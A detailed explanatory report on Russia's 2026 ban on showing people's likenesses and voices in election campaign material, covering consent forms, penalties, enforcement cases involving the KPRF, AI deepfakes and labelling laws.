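**An AI-generated crowd.** A poster showing only invented supporters is unlawful because each of them is a fictional human being.

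It is unclear whether the law allows an image of the party's candidate in front of an AI-generated crowd. The exception allows a candidate to appear among an indefinite circle of "persons", which could include computer-generated people. But "persons" could also mean only real people, like the other individuals in the exceptions. The general ban does not settle the question, because it does not apply where an exception does. The question matters in practice because image generators make it easy to add a crowd to a picture of an empty square.

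Uncle Fyodor, the boy in the Soviet cartoons about the village of Prostokvashino, is a fictional human being, so the law's plain wording forbids showing him. On this reading, a party with the rights to his cat Matroskin may show the cat, because it is an animal, but may not use its original voice, because that voice belonged to the actor Oleg Tabakov, who died in 2018.

A cartoon of a real politician is an easier case because it is a likeness of that politician. In 2016 the CEC said that the old rule did not apply to hand-drawn images, but the new text makes no exception for them. It also does not specify how simple a drawing must be before it no longer shows a human being. Read literally, the clause would cover a stick figure in a party leaflet's diagram of how to fill in a ballot paper, so a commission would have an argument for objecting to the diagram, however unreasonable the objection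 seemed.

A celebrity who is an adult Russian citizen may consent to the use of his cloned voice if none of the five restrictions applies to him. The text does not distinguish between computer-made and studio recordings. For well-known performers, foreign residence and foreign-agent status are probably the most likely obstacles.

The clauses do not define the scope of consent. A singer who records a message knows what it contains, but if he consents to a clone of his voice, the party can keep producing new sentences with it. The text does not require the party to get his approval for each one, or explain how he could withdraw his consent. Other laws may give him little protection, because the article on deceased actors still describes a separate personal right to one's voice as a possibility for future legislation.

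The consent exception applies only if the person shown is at least 18 and consents personally. Parents can usually agree to other uses of their child's picture, but they cannot consent on the child's behalf here. A candidate who wants a family portrait can include his wife if she is eligible and signs, but he cannot include his young children. He also cannot replace them with AI-generated children, because those would be fictional people.

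The Irkutsk bill also replaces "including" with "as well as" in an earlier part of the same article, probably the ban on involving minors in campaigning. If so, using minors' pictures would become a separate breach rather than one form of involvement. A party could not then defend a stock photograph of a child by arguing that the child took no part in its campaign.

It remains unclear whether a candidate can be shown in a crowd that includes children. The rule on minors, as the Supreme Court described it, makes no exception for crowds, although the phrase about crowds sets no age limit. A party photographing its candidate at a school opening would be safer keeping pupils out of the picture.

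## Consent documents, checks and penalties

Suppose a party in the September 2026 election wants to feature a popular actress who is not a candidate. It plans a leaflet that shows her beside its candidate and a television spot in which she talks over pictures of him. Both are lawful under the consent exception if she is eligible and signs a consent document. The party has to confirm her eligibility and get her signature before it distributes the leaflet or airs the spot.

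### The form the actress signs

The law leaves the form of the consent document to the CEC, which can change it without the Duma's approval. Putin signed the amendments on 2 May, so the commission had only a few weeks to approve a form before the campaign opened in the summer. Under the Irkutsk bill, the document has to confirm that the actress consents and that none of the five restrictions applies to her. The bill does not require a notary's stamp or certificates from the police or the courts. If the CEC's form does not require them, the part about restrictions is only her own declaration.

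The party may need a second consent, because the Irkutsk bill does not change the older rule that a supporter must agree in writing before a party quotes her. If the actress praises the candidate in the ad, the party is using both her voice and her opinion, and a careful lawyer would have her sign a consent for each.

### What the party can check

Foreign-agent status is the easiest restriction to check, because the Justice Ministry publishes its register. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma tightens rules for foreign agents* (2026) reports that it lists more than 1,200 people and organisations. The ministry can add a name at any time, including after campaign leaflets have been printed. Under rules the Duma tightened in June, a person whose removal is refused must wait a year before applying again.

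The actress can order a certificate from the Interior Ministry showing whether she has any criminal convictions. It would not show a finding that she had displayed extremist symbols, because that is an administrative offence, not a crime. No public register lists Russians who have a second passport or a foreign residence permit, so the party has to take her word on both.

Involvement in a banned organisation is the hardest to rule out. The authorities publish lists of organisations that courts have banned as extremist or terrorist, but they do not list everyone who once gave one of them money or shared its posts. The actress herself may not know whether a court would count what she did as involvement.

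A false or mistaken declaration does not necessarily lead to a fine for the party. According to the Supreme Court, judges must establish fault before they punish anyone for unlawful campaign material. The court gives the example of a postman, who commits no offence if he delivers unlawful leaflets on his employer's orders. On the same principle, a party that relied on the actress's signature would have a reasonable defence. The leaflet would still be unlawful, and the party would have to stop using it.

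### The label for people affiliated with a foreign agent

If the actress once worked for a media outlet on the foreign agents register, she is probably only "affiliated" with a foreign agent, and the Irkutsk bill requires a label stating this on both the leaflet and the spot. If the ministry registers the actress herself, her appearance is unlawful even with a label.

The consent document has to cover only the five restrictions. Affiliation is not one of them, so the party has to ask her about it separately.

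The party also has to decide what the label should look like. For candidates affiliated with a foreign agent, the Supreme Court requires the statute's exact words, at the size the law sets, with no comment added. The Irkutsk clause on other people doesn't set the wording or the size. Copying the candidates' label would be safest, though a party might well decide that an endorsement with that notice isn't worth printing.

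The rules on quoting foreign agents are looser than those on showing their faces. Campaign material may quote a foreign agent if a label comes before the quotation and the party tells the commission whom it quoted. However, it may not quote what anyone without the right to campaign has said about a party or candidate. Together, these rules seem to let a party quote an exiled economist on inflation but not on United Russia.

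### From the printer to the letterbox

A party can start campaigning on the day it decides on its nominations. The Supreme Court does not count material about a person as campaigning until that person becomes a candidate, so the likeness rule does not apply before then.

The Irkutsk bill adds the ban on likenesses and the affiliation label to what is most likely the clause on making campaign material. It adds the consent document to the next clause, which seems to be about distribution. The court treats both ordering and producing material as "making" it. If these readings of the clauses are right, a leaflet with Lenin on it is unlawful as soon as the party orders it. A leaflet with the actress, who has signed, becomes unlawful only if the party hands it out without filing her consent document.

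The only new step is filing the form, which the party submits with the specimen leaflet and the usual papers. At a regional election in Irkutsk, data on any payment of more than 50,000 roubles from an election fund must be published online, so the public would also see what a large print run cost.

### From the studio to the broadcast

Campaigning on television, in newspapers and in online media begins about four weeks before the vote. Under the counting method in the Supreme Court's guidance, the period for the September election ran from 22 August until midnight local time at the start of 18 September, the first day of voting.

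The party first signs a written contract with the broadcaster and sends it the finished spot. Then, before the first broadcast, the party gives the election commission a copy of the spot and the usual notice of whose pictures it used. The Irkutsk bill extends this notice to candidates whose voices the spot reproduces. The party submits the consent document at the same time.

A party can use an actress more easily than a governor, because holders of state office may not campaign on television or in newspapers unless they are registered candidates. A governor who is not standing could sign a consent document and appear on a leaflet, but a television spot in which he endorses the party would probably break this older rule. The same applies to Putin, so United Russia's new freedom to use him when he is not on its list is more useful for leaflets than for broadcasts.

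The ban also has less effect on attacks on television than on those in leaflets and online. Before May 2026, parties and candidates already could not use their airtime to urge people to vote against a rival or to create a negative attitude towards one, so a spot attacking an opponent was unlawful whether or not it used a fake likeness.

### Posts and channels

Campaign material on the internet must follow the same content rules as a leaflet. The Supreme Court counts anything that lets an unlimited group of people receive the material as distribution. The owner of a website, social media page or messenger channel can be liable for what is on it, even without any connection to a party. A pensioner who posts a KPRF poster with Lenin on a public page is therefore at some risk, although the court would have to find her at fault.

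A screenshot can serve as evidence if it shows the page's address and the date and time, so deleting the post may not remove the evidence of it.

Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, restricts access to many foreign platforms, and posting campaign material on a restricted platform is itself an offence. Telegram's status was unclear in 2026. The Federal Antimonopoly Service, which polices advertising, had said that advertisements there were illegal, but on 25 March it promised not to penalise them until the end of the year. In April the CEC took the view that candidates could campaign online except on restricted platforms, and www1.ru's *Central Election Commission Allows Campaigning for State Duma Elections on Telegram* (2026) reported this as permission to use Telegram. The likeness rule would apply to campaign posts on Telegram as it does elsewhere.

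### Who pays for a breach

The main offence is in Article 5.12, part 1, of the Code of Administrative Offences, which covers making or distributing campaign material in breach of election law. Because it refers to election law as a whole, the Duma did not have to write a new offence for cloned voices or missing consent documents. The Supreme Court's guidance also explains how neighbouring articles apply:

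| Breach | Article of the Code | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden likeness or voice in a leaflet, spot or post | 5.12, part 1 | Customer, maker or distributor |
| Distribution before filing the required papers | 5.12, part 1 | Whoever distributes the material |
| An attack on a rival in a party's television airtime | 5.8 | Candidate, party or its officials |
| Campaigning outside the permitted period | 5.10 | Citizens, officials or organisations |
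| Campaigning by a foreign agent, or involving minors in it | 5.11 | The barred person, or whoever involved the minor |
| A newspaper advertisement that does not say who paid | 5.5, part 1 | Editor-in-chief or the organisation behind the paper |

The Code sets different fines for citizens, officials and organisations. The guidance does not list the amounts.

The court holds both the customer and the people who did the work liable for an unlawful leaflet. A designer who generates a picture of a fictional steelworker could therefore be fined along with the party that asked for it, and so could the printer. This gives even firms with no interest in politics a reason to ask for the consent document before printing and to refuse doubtful jobs.

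A court may not punish a registered candidate for an administrative offence unless a prosecutor consents before the ruling. The court does not need this consent to punish the printer or the designer.

Police officers, prosecutors, Roskomnadzor officials and authorised members of election commissions can all open a case. It normally goes to a magistrate, who must decide it within five days, with no extension. The defendant then has five days to appeal, and the appeal court must rule within five days of receiving the case. A contested fine can take two weeks or more, which is too slow to settle a dispute that begins just before the vote. The courts have a year to impose the penalty, so a leaflet from September 2026 could still lead to a fine in the summer of 2027.

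The election commission can act sooner, by finding a leaflet unlawful and telling the party to withdraw it, as commissions did in Moscow in 2016 and Chelyabinsk in 2025. Under Article 56 of the Basic Guarantees Law, it can also ask the police to stop the distribution and seize the copies. By then the party has paid for the whole print run, and if the order comes in the last week of the campaign, it may have no time to print another. This risk probably deters a large party more than the fine does.

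A candidate most likely cannot lose his registration for a forbidden picture alone. The Basic Guarantees Law lists the grounds on which a court can cancel a registration. Before the 2026 amendments, these included breaches of the first two paragraphs of Article 56, but not of Article 48, which contains the rule on likenesses. In March 2026, Ilinyh proposed that campaigns should risk losing their registration for breaking rules on AI, which also suggests that they did not already face this penalty.

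A candidate risks more by deceiving voters. The Supreme Court places the ban on misleading images and recordings passed off as genuine in paragraph 1.1 of Article 56, so it falls within those grounds. A candidate who circulates a convincing deepfake of a rival could therefore lose his place on the ballot. Printing an ordinary portrait of Lenin would probably bring only a fine and the loss of the leaflets.

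### What is out of date in the 2024 guidance

The court issued its guidance on 25 June 2024, almost two years before the amendments. Most of what it covers on procedure, fault and liability should still hold, because it does not depend on whose picture a party may use. The section on whom a party may show describes the law before the amendments.

Some of its passages on foreign agents are also obsolete, because they explain how candidates who are foreign agents must label their campaign material, and foreign agents can no longer stand for election. The labels for candidates who are only affiliated with a foreign agent remain relevant.

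### How Irkutsk copied the rule

Each region must bring its election statutes into line with the Basic Guarantees Law. The Irkutsk bill adds the new rules to two statutes from 2011 and amends their clauses on filing, making and distributing material to refer to those rules. It was to take effect ten days after official publication, so it could not have been in force before the last days of June.

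The federal ban applied in Irkutsk even without being copied into the regional statute. Copying it mainly helps local election officials, who can find the whole procedure in the statute they already use. It also removes any doubt about penalties, because the Code penalizes breaches of election law and the Supreme Court counts regional statutes as part of that law.

For municipal elections, the Irkutsk bill lets a party show only the candidates it has nominated at "the corresponding municipal elections" without a consent document. This small difference in wording matters when several elections fall on the same days. If the party wants its better-known Duma candidate on a leaflet for the town council, that candidate has to sign a consent form like any other supporter, and the party has to file it with the commission running the local vote.

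## How election commissions applied the ban in 2026

In 2026, officials used the ban against a party's own campaign material in only one clear case, which concerned a newspaper photograph of a Lenin statue. The case did not involve AI or anyone's voice.

### The Lenin monument in Tyumen

In August 2026 the KPRF's branch in the Tyumen region of western Siberia had 20,000 copies of a campaign newspaper ready for the elections to the State Duma and the regional parliament. A section called "Good Deeds" included an item, with a photograph, about a monument to Lenin that went up in the town of Tobolsk in 2024. According to Argumenty Nedeli, the KPRF's leader, Gennady Zyuganov, paid for the statue and Communist deputies paid for landscaping the square around it. The town later received the statue as a gift.

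Nikolai Shadrin, a member of the regional election commission, objected to the photograph because of the ban on showing dead people. Tamara Kazantseva, who heads the regional party branch and its group in the regional parliament, said the Communists cited Article 1276 of the Civil Code, which lets anyone reproduce works of art that stand in public places. She said Shadrin sent the newspaper to the CEC in Moscow, which replied that the party could not distribute it.

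The party's argument was weak because Article 1276 is a rule of copyright law. It lets a newspaper print a picture of the statue without the sculptor's permission, but the election rule is about the person the statue depicts. The KPRF might have done better to argue that the photograph showed a town landmark, not a man, though a court could easily have rejected that too.

The party never went to court. Kazantseva said the Communists knew they would not win, and the KPRF's central committee advised her not to waste time on a lawsuit. The branch printed another 20,000 copies with a photograph of Kazantseva in place of the statue. Using her photograph was lawful if she was one of the party's candidates or had signed a consent document. The commission did not object to the new version.

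The reprint cost 52,000 roubles, about $610 at the time, or 2.60 roubles a copy. The objection came about a month before the vote, so the party had time to replace the newspaper. It kept the original copies and promised to hand them out after the election, when they would no longer count as campaign material.

### Whether the commission rejected the newspapers

Press accounts differ on what the commission did. The business daily Kommersant, which broke the story on 20 August, reported in *Я себя от Ленина чищу* (2026) that the commission had rejected the 20,000 newspapers. Argumenty Nedeli wrote that the commission had found the print run unlawful, although the article's subheading attributes this finding to the CEC. Meduza, summarising Kommersant's report in English, wrote that Shadrin objected and a reprint followed.

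Meduza and Argumenty Nedeli also carry a statement from the commission, which said that it had not officially received any KPRF newspaper with the monument in it, but that such a newspaper would break the law.

This statement is the best evidence of what happened, and it suggests that the commission never made a formal decision. None of the accounts gives a vote date or resolution number. Kazantseva also describes Shadrin's objection and Moscow's answer but doesn't mention a ruling. Most likely Shadrin saw a copy before the party formally filed a specimen, and the party dropped the newspaper once it heard the CEC's view.

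In the Chelyabinsk case the KPRF had a formal decision it could challenge in court, but in Tyumen it had only a warning. To get a decision it could challenge there, it would probably have had to file the newspaper anyway and risk a fine and the seizure of the copies over one photograph.

Kommersant wrote that this informal advice was apparently the first time the ban on showing the dead had had an effect in practice. Argumenty Nedeli called it the first practical precedent without that qualification, which is too strong for informal advice. Given the Supreme Court's 2024 guidance, it was also the first only under the 2026 wording.

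### The CEC on monuments and portraits

Kazantseva is the only source for the CEC's answer. The CEC does not seem to have published any clarification on monuments or portraits under the new rule, so it is unclear whether it took a general position or only considered one newspaper. The Tyumen commission did state a general rule that campaign material may not lawfully include monuments to dead people or paintings of them.

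The CEC had been more lenient in 2016, though accounts of its position differ. The Moscow Times reported that the CEC exempted both dead people and drawings. A post on Alexei Navalny's website, *The following has been established experimentally*, said that the KPRF had asked about Stalin and that the CEC had allowed drawn images of a person but not photographs. The post was defending Nikolai Lyaskin's cartoons of Putin, which may explain its focus on drawings. On either account, the CEC would probably have accepted a statue of Lenin in 2016, because it is an artist's work and shows a dead man. If Kazantseva is right, the CEC had changed its position by August 2026, after the Duma amended the law.

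The political analyst Konstantin Kalachev said the objection was formally correct but in essence a mockery. He said this reading could rule out almost any monument to a historical figure, such as the Red Square statue of Minin and Pozharsky, who led the army that drove Polish forces out of Moscow in 1612. In his view, the reading also cuts today's parties off from their ideological predecessors.

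The Tyumen reading would also affect parties that do not use dead heroes in their campaigns. Russian politicians of all parties lay flowers at war memorials, many of which depict a soldier. The general ban covers both real and invented people, so a campaign picture of such a memorial could break the rule. A leaflet about pensions could also break it by showing a 500-rouble note, which has a statue of Peter the Great on it. Commissions presumably allow such pictures. If they do, they are applying a narrower rule than the one the Tyumen commission announced, and no published text defines its limits.

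### Nikolai Bondarenko's picture in Udmurtia

The next dispute was about a living person, Nikolai Bondarenko, a Communist politician from Saratov and a blogger with an audience of more than a million. In 2026 he headed the KPRF's regional list for Udmurtia, a republic west of the Urals, and the neighbouring Perm territory.

On 21 August a court in Saratov fined Nikolai Bondarenko, a Communist Party (KPRF) candidate for the State Duma, 1,000 roubles (about $12) for displaying extremist symbols. Meduza's *Russia drops Communist Party candidate from State Duma race* (2026) reports that he lost his place over a photograph of Navalny. According to the radio station Govorit Moskva's *ЦИК аннулировал регистрацию кандидата от КПРФ Николая Бондаренко* (2026), he said that the post was old and came from a fake Telegram account. On 7 September the Central Election Commission (CEC) cancelled his registration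 by 12 votes to one. Georgy Kamnev, speaking for the KPRF at the meeting, urged the commission to stop removing the party's candidates and said that courts were judging people for posts many years old.

The court punished Bondarenko for displaying a banned symbol, which is an offence at any time, whether or not the post is campaign material. The likeness ban played no part in this decision, even though the case concerned a picture of Navalny, who died in 2024.

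His removal left the KPRF in Udmurtia with a large stock of material showing his face. Less than a day later, a voter complained to the regional election commission that she had recognised Bondarenko among several party candidates on a leaflet. The commission told the party to stop distributing such leaflets, take down its banners of him and delete its posts, as Kommersant's *Коммунисты потеряли лицо* (2026) ("The Communists lose face") reported on 14 September. The party removed the banners. It said it had already handed out the leaflets and could not control what private individuals did with them, so "provocations" were possible.

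It is unclear which clause the commission relied on. The likeness rule would have supported its order, because a party may show the candidates it has nominated and Bondarenko was no longer a candidate. The finding about extremist symbols also meant the party could not have kept him on as a consenting supporter.

However, the commission could have acted on other grounds, such as that the leaflets misled voters about who was standing. It could have given the same order before May 2026 under the old rule on pictures, which allowed only those of candidates. The case therefore does not count as a use of the new ban. Even if the commission cited the new clauses, they left the KPRF no worse off than it would have been under the old ones.

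Anyone who wants a court to cancel a candidate's registration must file the claim at least eight days before voting begins, according to Kommersant's *Подсчет уволенников* (2026), a review of why candidates left the Duma race. This deadline does not apply when a candidate is punished for an extremism offence, so any party that prints ten candidates on one leaflet can lose the whole print run at the last moment if one of them is removed.

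Kommersant's review lists grounds for removing candidates from the ballot that range from copyright breaches to extremism offences. Breaching copyright may therefore be riskier for a candidate than breaching the likeness ban, which most likely isn't grounds for removal.

### Arrests and a billboard during the voting

On 20 September, the last day of voting, police in Izhevsk, the capital of Udmurtia, took three KPRF members to a police station for distributing campaign material with Bondarenko's image, according to Kommersant's *Трех коммунистов в Ижевске задержали за листовки с изображением Бондаренко* (2026). It is unclear whether the leaflets were left over from those the party said it had already handed out.

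The legal basis for the detentions is also unclear, but the police did not need the likeness ban. Campaigning was illegal throughout the three days of voting, as *В Тюменской области стартовал период предвыборной агитации* (2026) had reported in the regional newspaper Tyumenskaya Oblast Segodnya in August. The police could have detained the three even for handing out a leaflet that showed only registered candidates. Bondarenko's face may still have drawn their attention, since the election commission had told the party to stop using it.

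On 23 September Kommersant reported another decision from Udmurtia, where the regional commission had upheld a complaint about a KPRF banner on a digital billboard in Izhevsk. The headline, *КПРФ в Удмуртии привлекут за трансляцию баннера на уличном экране в дни выборов* (2026), describes the offence as showing the banner on the days of the election. This points to the rule against campaigning during the vote, and nothing in the report suggests a problem with anyone's likeness. Printed posters that a party lawfully put up before the vote may normally stay where they are, but the commission may have treated a screen differently because it keeps showing the advertisement.

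### Other parties and AI-made likenesses

Press reports found in a limited search describe four disputes over parties' own material, all involving the KPRF. Officials clearly relied on the ban only in the Tyumen dispute. The order about Bondarenko's picture and the detentions in Izhevsk may have been connected to the ban, but the billboard decision almost certainly was not.

The search found no case against the LDPR, United Russia or any other party, and no case about an AI-made likeness. For United Russia, this is very weak evidence that no case exists, because the search did not include the party's name. Ten parties were on the federal ballot, and many of them also ran in the regional elections.

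The KPRF could top such a list even if every commission were impartial, because it uses Lenin and Stalin in its campaigning more than other parties use any dead figure. United Russia relies mainly on living politicians, who can stand as candidates or sign a consent document. The LDPR was at greater risk than United Russia because of its late leader, Zhirinovsky. It may have left him out of its material to avoid trouble, or a commission may have raised the matter privately, as in Tyumen.

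Showing that commissions enforced the ban selectively would require comparing how they treated similar pictures from different parties. A United Russia leaflet picturing a war memorial would be a good comparison with the Tyumen newspaper, but no such case is known.

Complaints of unequal treatment long predate the 2026 amendments. The 2016 post on Navalny's website, which was not a neutral source, said that the commission that stopped Lyaskin's cartoons had overlooked a United Russia candidate from the emergencies ministry arriving at campaign events in a real fire engine with its lights flashing.

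There is stronger evidence that the authorities used other rules against United Russia's challengers. Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) reports that they removed many of these challengers in single-member districts during the campaign, mainly through fines for "extremism" and criminal cases over "fake news" and "discrediting the army". The likeness ban had a smaller effect in Tyumen, where the KPRF had to drop one photograph and pay for a reprint.

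The lack of AI cases may partly mean that parties used little AI. On 24 August Vedomosti's *Почему нейросети не будут массово использовать в агитации накануне выборов* (2026) predicted that campaigns would not use AI on a large scale before the vote, and described it as a tool for fighting opponents. People who attack an opponent with a deepfake have reason to do so anonymously, so the deepfake would not appear in a case about a party's own material.

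AI-made pictures could also have gone unnoticed, as Ilinyh had warned. The breadth of the ban makes them even harder to count. For example, a leaflet showing a nurse whom nobody can identify is unlawful whether she is a real model who has not signed a consent document or an AI-generated image. A commission can object to the leaflet without finding out which she is, and a newspaper would then have no reason to mention AI.

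Press reports probably miss a good deal of enforcement of every kind. The Tyumen case produced no formal decision, and the details are public largely because Kazantseva was willing to discuss them. The press would not normally report it if another party quietly changed the photograph, a printer refused the job, or a party's lawyer removed Lenin before the commission saw the page.

Local coverage is also thin. Russian Election Monitor writes that virtually all independent Russian media now work from exile and that their sites are blocked in Russia. The September vote included elections for the State Duma, regional parliaments, eight governors and local offices, so a dispute over a leaflet for a town council could easily have gone unreported. Russian Election Monitor also cites an online map of violations with about 217 reports of coercion and administrative abuse. Such maps sometimes include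 complaints about campaign material that no newspaper has covered.

Fines are another gap, because few reporters attend magistrates' hearings, and some penalties for leaflets from the 2026 campaign may still be to come.

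## Deepfakes from outside the official campaigns

An election commission can apply the likeness ban to a party's newspaper because the party prints its name on it and files a copy. People who want to deceive voters with a deepfake usually do neither, and some of the most damaging fakes would not count as campaign material.

### Where the ban stops

If a Telegram channel with no named owner posted an AI-made video of a candidate mocking pensioners a week before the vote, the ban would most likely cover it, because the video turns voters against a candidate and anyone can watch it. The provision on deceptive recordings would also cover it. But nobody files the video and no printer checks it, so the commission learns of it at the same time as voters. The authorities then have to work out who made or posted it before they can fine anyone.

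Since 2021, the Central Election Commission and the regional commissions have been able to ask Roskomnadzor to restrict access to online campaign material that breaks election law, even if they don't know who made it. Outside election law, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue over damage to his reputation or the use of his image without consent, and knowingly spreading damaging lies about someone is the crime of slander. A court is unlikely to decide such a case before polling day, so in the last week only blocking is much use, and a copy on another channel may need a new request.

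If the maker is a foreigner, the video also breaks an older rule that bars foreigners from any campaigning in Russian elections. This makes little practical difference when the maker lives abroad and has no property in Russia. Blocking is again the main enforcement tool, but it does little to stop people who already use a VPN to reach platforms that Roskomnadzor has restricted.

Even as written, the ban usually doesn't cover fabricated footage of a polling station, the kind of fake that worried Pamfilova in 2025, because such footage need not be campaign material. The provision on deceptive campaign recordings has the same limit.

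Several general laws could apply instead:

- **False information.** Article 13.15 of the Code of Administrative Offences punishes people who knowingly pass off false information of public importance as reliable, if it creates a threat such as mass disorder. The Prosecutor General's office can have such material blocked without going to court.
- **Obstruction.** Article 141 of the Criminal Code covers obstructing voters or election commissions, with heavier penalties where deception is involved. It fits a fake that sends voters to the wrong address better than one that only makes them doubt the result.
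- **Hacking.** Anyone who breaks into a polling station's video feed commits a computer crime, whether or not they use AI to change the picture.

The rule on false information requires someone to decide that the footage is false, which is the entire dispute over a video of ballot stuffing. The likeness ban requires no such decision, so a commission could object to a genuine photograph of a Lenin statue.

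### Compulsory labels

A duty to label AI-made video would, at least in principle, have applied to all these fakes, whether or not they were campaign material. The Duma was considering a bill to impose such a duty while it worked on the likeness ban. Digital Policy Alert's *Russia* (2026) lists the bill as No. 1069302-8, under deliberation from 14 November 2025.

The information policy committee advised against compulsory labels on 15 April. According to Business Magazine, its deputy chairman, Anton Gorelikin, said that "90% of the entire internet" would need a label, while scammers would not label anything. He also doubted that labels would do much against illegal uses of AI. The bill in question was most likely No. 1069302-8, which the Duma rejected on 10 June.

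The 90% figure was probably not meant literally. If the bill covered only video, as Digital Policy Alert's summary indicates, it would not have applied to most of the internet. But Gorelikin had a point about borderline cases. Phones and editing programs use AI to sharpen pictures, remove noise and translate speech, so a broad labeling requirement could put labels on so many harmless clips that viewers would stop noticing them.

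His point about scammers is stronger, because someone who forges a video of a candidate has no reason to disclose that it is fake. Labels could even help the forger if viewers came to assume that unlabelled clips were real. But compulsory labelling would give platforms a simple reason to remove an unlabelled fake. They would only have to establish that AI made the video, without deciding whether it was false, harmful or part of a campaign. How useful this would be depends on how well platforms can detect AI-made video.

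The Duma passed the likeness ban six days after the committee called compulsory labels excessive. The two decisions are compatible because commissions already received specimens of campaign material and checked the faces in them, so the ban added one item to their checks, while nobody was doing anything similar for the whole internet. This left Russia with a strict rule for parties that identify themselves and no labelling rule for everyone else.

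### The AI law of July 2026

The Duma took up labels again within a month, in a general law on AI. The bill passed its first reading on 7 July and the other two on 8 July, according to Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI*. Most of the law has little to do with elections. For example, it defines "sovereign" and "national" AI models and lets the government decide where no other models may be used.

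Putin signed the law on 26 July. According to RIA Novosti's *Путин подписал закон о маркировке контента, созданного с применением ИИ* (2026), its labelling clause says that anyone who uses a large foundation model (a general-purpose AI system trained on a great deal of data) to make audio or visual material may add a warning that AI was involved. Sites and apps with more than 500,000 users a day must provide a way to put the warning on personal pages. The user and the model's provider agree on the warning's format and placement.

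Labels are therefore optional. The clause may also not cover some common tools, since a small program that only swaps faces is arguably not a large foundation model. If each provider agrees its own label format with its users, viewers may have to learn several warnings.

The law took effect on 1 September, but Meduza reports that its labelling clause does not take effect until 1 March 2027, too late to affect the September election.

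Some publishers label AI content anyway. The news site Life.ru illustrated its article about deepfakes at the election, *Канье Уэст, инопланетянин и бегемот* (2026), with a picture its staff had made in ChatGPT, and said so in the caption. The July law helps users like Life.ru, but the CEC was worried about a different kind of user.

### The bill on criminal penalties

On 12 August Vedomosti reported that the Duma had received a bill to toughen criminal liability for crimes committed with AI and deepfakes. This may be the bill that Rossiyskaya Gazeta described in July, or a second one with the same aim.

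The July bill would increase sentences for existing crimes, such as fraud or slander, but would not make a fake a crime by itself. A person who posted an invented scene of ballot stuffing would face a heavier sentence only if prosecutors could charge the person under an existing article of the Criminal Code.

There was no sign by early December that the Duma had voted on the August bill. Bills carry over to a new Duma, so the deputies elected in September can still take it up. They cannot apply it to the 2026 campaign, because the constitution forbids increasing punishments retroactively.

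### How campaigns used AI

In August Vedomosti had expected that campaigns would not use AI on a mass scale, though it said AI had become a tool against opponents. The ban plausibly explains both. It prohibited the images a party would most want to generate, such as invented supporters, dead leaders and rivals in embarrassing situations. Parties could still generate pictures without people and avatars of their own candidates, but they could simply photograph those candidates instead. Anonymous attackers could ignore the ban and use the same tools as before.

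The ban also left parties free to use AI where nobody would see it. They could use a language model to write speeches, answer letters or sort voters' complaints by district, because none of these tasks involves a likeness or a voice. Low use of AI in leaflets is therefore a poor measure of how much the parties used it in their offices.

On 19 November, Vedomosti's *Эксперты оценили влияние ИИ на выборы 2026 года* (2026), a retrospective on AI's effect on the vote, reported that voters had learned to recognise low-quality AI content. This suggests that they had seen enough of it to learn from. The report is weak evidence about good fakes, because viewers who mistake a fake for a real recording do not know they have seen one.

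There seems to be no documented case from the 2026 campaign of a deepfake of a particular candidate with a known maker or an independent expert's confirmation that it was fake. Some probably existed, but a clip can influence voters in a local chat group and disappear without any journalist seeing it.

### What the counts show

The best figures on deepfakes in Russia end in December 2025. They come from Dialog Regions, a state-backed non-profit that monitors false information online, in a presentation called *Опыт противодействия АНО «Диалог Регионы» генеративному контенту* (2026). It counts the deepfakes that the organisation detected on all subjects:

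| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| 2024 | 4 | 5 | 46 | 29 | 84 |
| 2025 | 68 | 93 | 178 | 288 | 627 |

The total rose more than sevenfold in 2025, and the number for mid-2026 was probably higher. Elections do not explain the rise very well. Dialog Regions found four deepfakes in the first quarter of 2024, when Russia held a presidential election. The highest number came in the last quarter of 2025, after the regional elections. Better detection may also explain some of the increase.

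The organisation says it detected 8 million fakes of all kinds in 2025, so by its own count deepfakes were still a small part of the problem. The 8 million may not be directly comparable with the 627, since a figure that large probably includes every copy of a false post, while 627 looks like a count of separate deepfakes. Even so, people who want to mislead Russians online have mostly done it without AI-made video.

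### Warnings before the vote

In November 2025 the CEC's secretary, Natalya Budarina, told a congress of election observers that deepfakes were circulating, according to www1.ru, whose headline forecast more of them before the Duma vote. She mentioned them as part of an "information war", along with attacks that overload the CEC's computers and floods of complaints about violations that had not happened.

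In July Vladimir Dzhabarov's commission in the Federation Council blamed Western countries. Dzhabarov told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that Russia's opponents had tested new methods of interference in Moldova and Armenia over the previous two years, and that "extremists" were moving to more complex methods, including AI. The article gives no example of an AI-made fake aimed at the Duma election. He also said these opponents still relied mainly on foreign agents and "other traitors", so AI was a secondary threat even by his account.

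On 17 September, the day before voting began, Pamfilova warned more specifically that an intruder could use AI to alter the live video from a polling station, so that a person there would appear to do something completely different. Parlamentskaya Gazeta and the state broadcaster's site Vesti both report her saying that the CEC had encountered AI-altered pictures and videos at earlier elections, but neither gives an example or a number.

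An intruder could, in principle, use AI to alter live video from a polling station. The camera sends its video over a network to a server, which passes it on to viewers. An intruder who controls a point on that route can feed the frames into an AI system that keeps the room, lighting and clothes but changes the person's movements, then send the altered frames onwards. A delay of a few seconds would not reveal the substitution. The attack would not change a recording stored in the camera or on a computer at the polling station, so comparing that recording with the video viewers received would expose it.

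Breaking into an official broadcast to alter it also takes much more work than making a fake from scratch. A forger who wants viewers to believe in ballot stuffing can generate a shaky phone video and post it. An altered official broadcast would be more convincing, but voters would have to watch it or come across a copy. In 2021 the CEC gave only parties, candidates and observers access to the broadcasts. If the same limits applied in 2026, few voters could have watched the altered version live.

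Vedomosti put the warning more strongly on 18 September, with a headline that the CEC expected AI to replace what was happening at polling stations. Pamfilova had described only what AI could do. There are no reports that anyone altered a broadcast during the three days of voting.

### The deepfakes of 19 September

On the second day of voting, Pamfilova said that deepfakes were now circulating and that she expected their number to grow, RIA Novosti reported in a one-line news flash. She called the danger "very high", according to RT's *Памфилова заявила об опасности производства дипфейков с помощью ИИ на выборах* (2026).

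Reports of Pamfilova's briefings that day describe AI-made videos in some detail, but only ones used to show what the technology can do. In one, the American rapper Kanye West, an alien and a pensioner with a hippopotamus vote in the Duma election. Lenta.ru, citing the news agency TASS, adds the Joker. Pamfilova called the video "pure virtual" rubbish and said the human mind was digging itself a very deep pit. Vesti credits its still from the video to the CEC's page on the social network VK.

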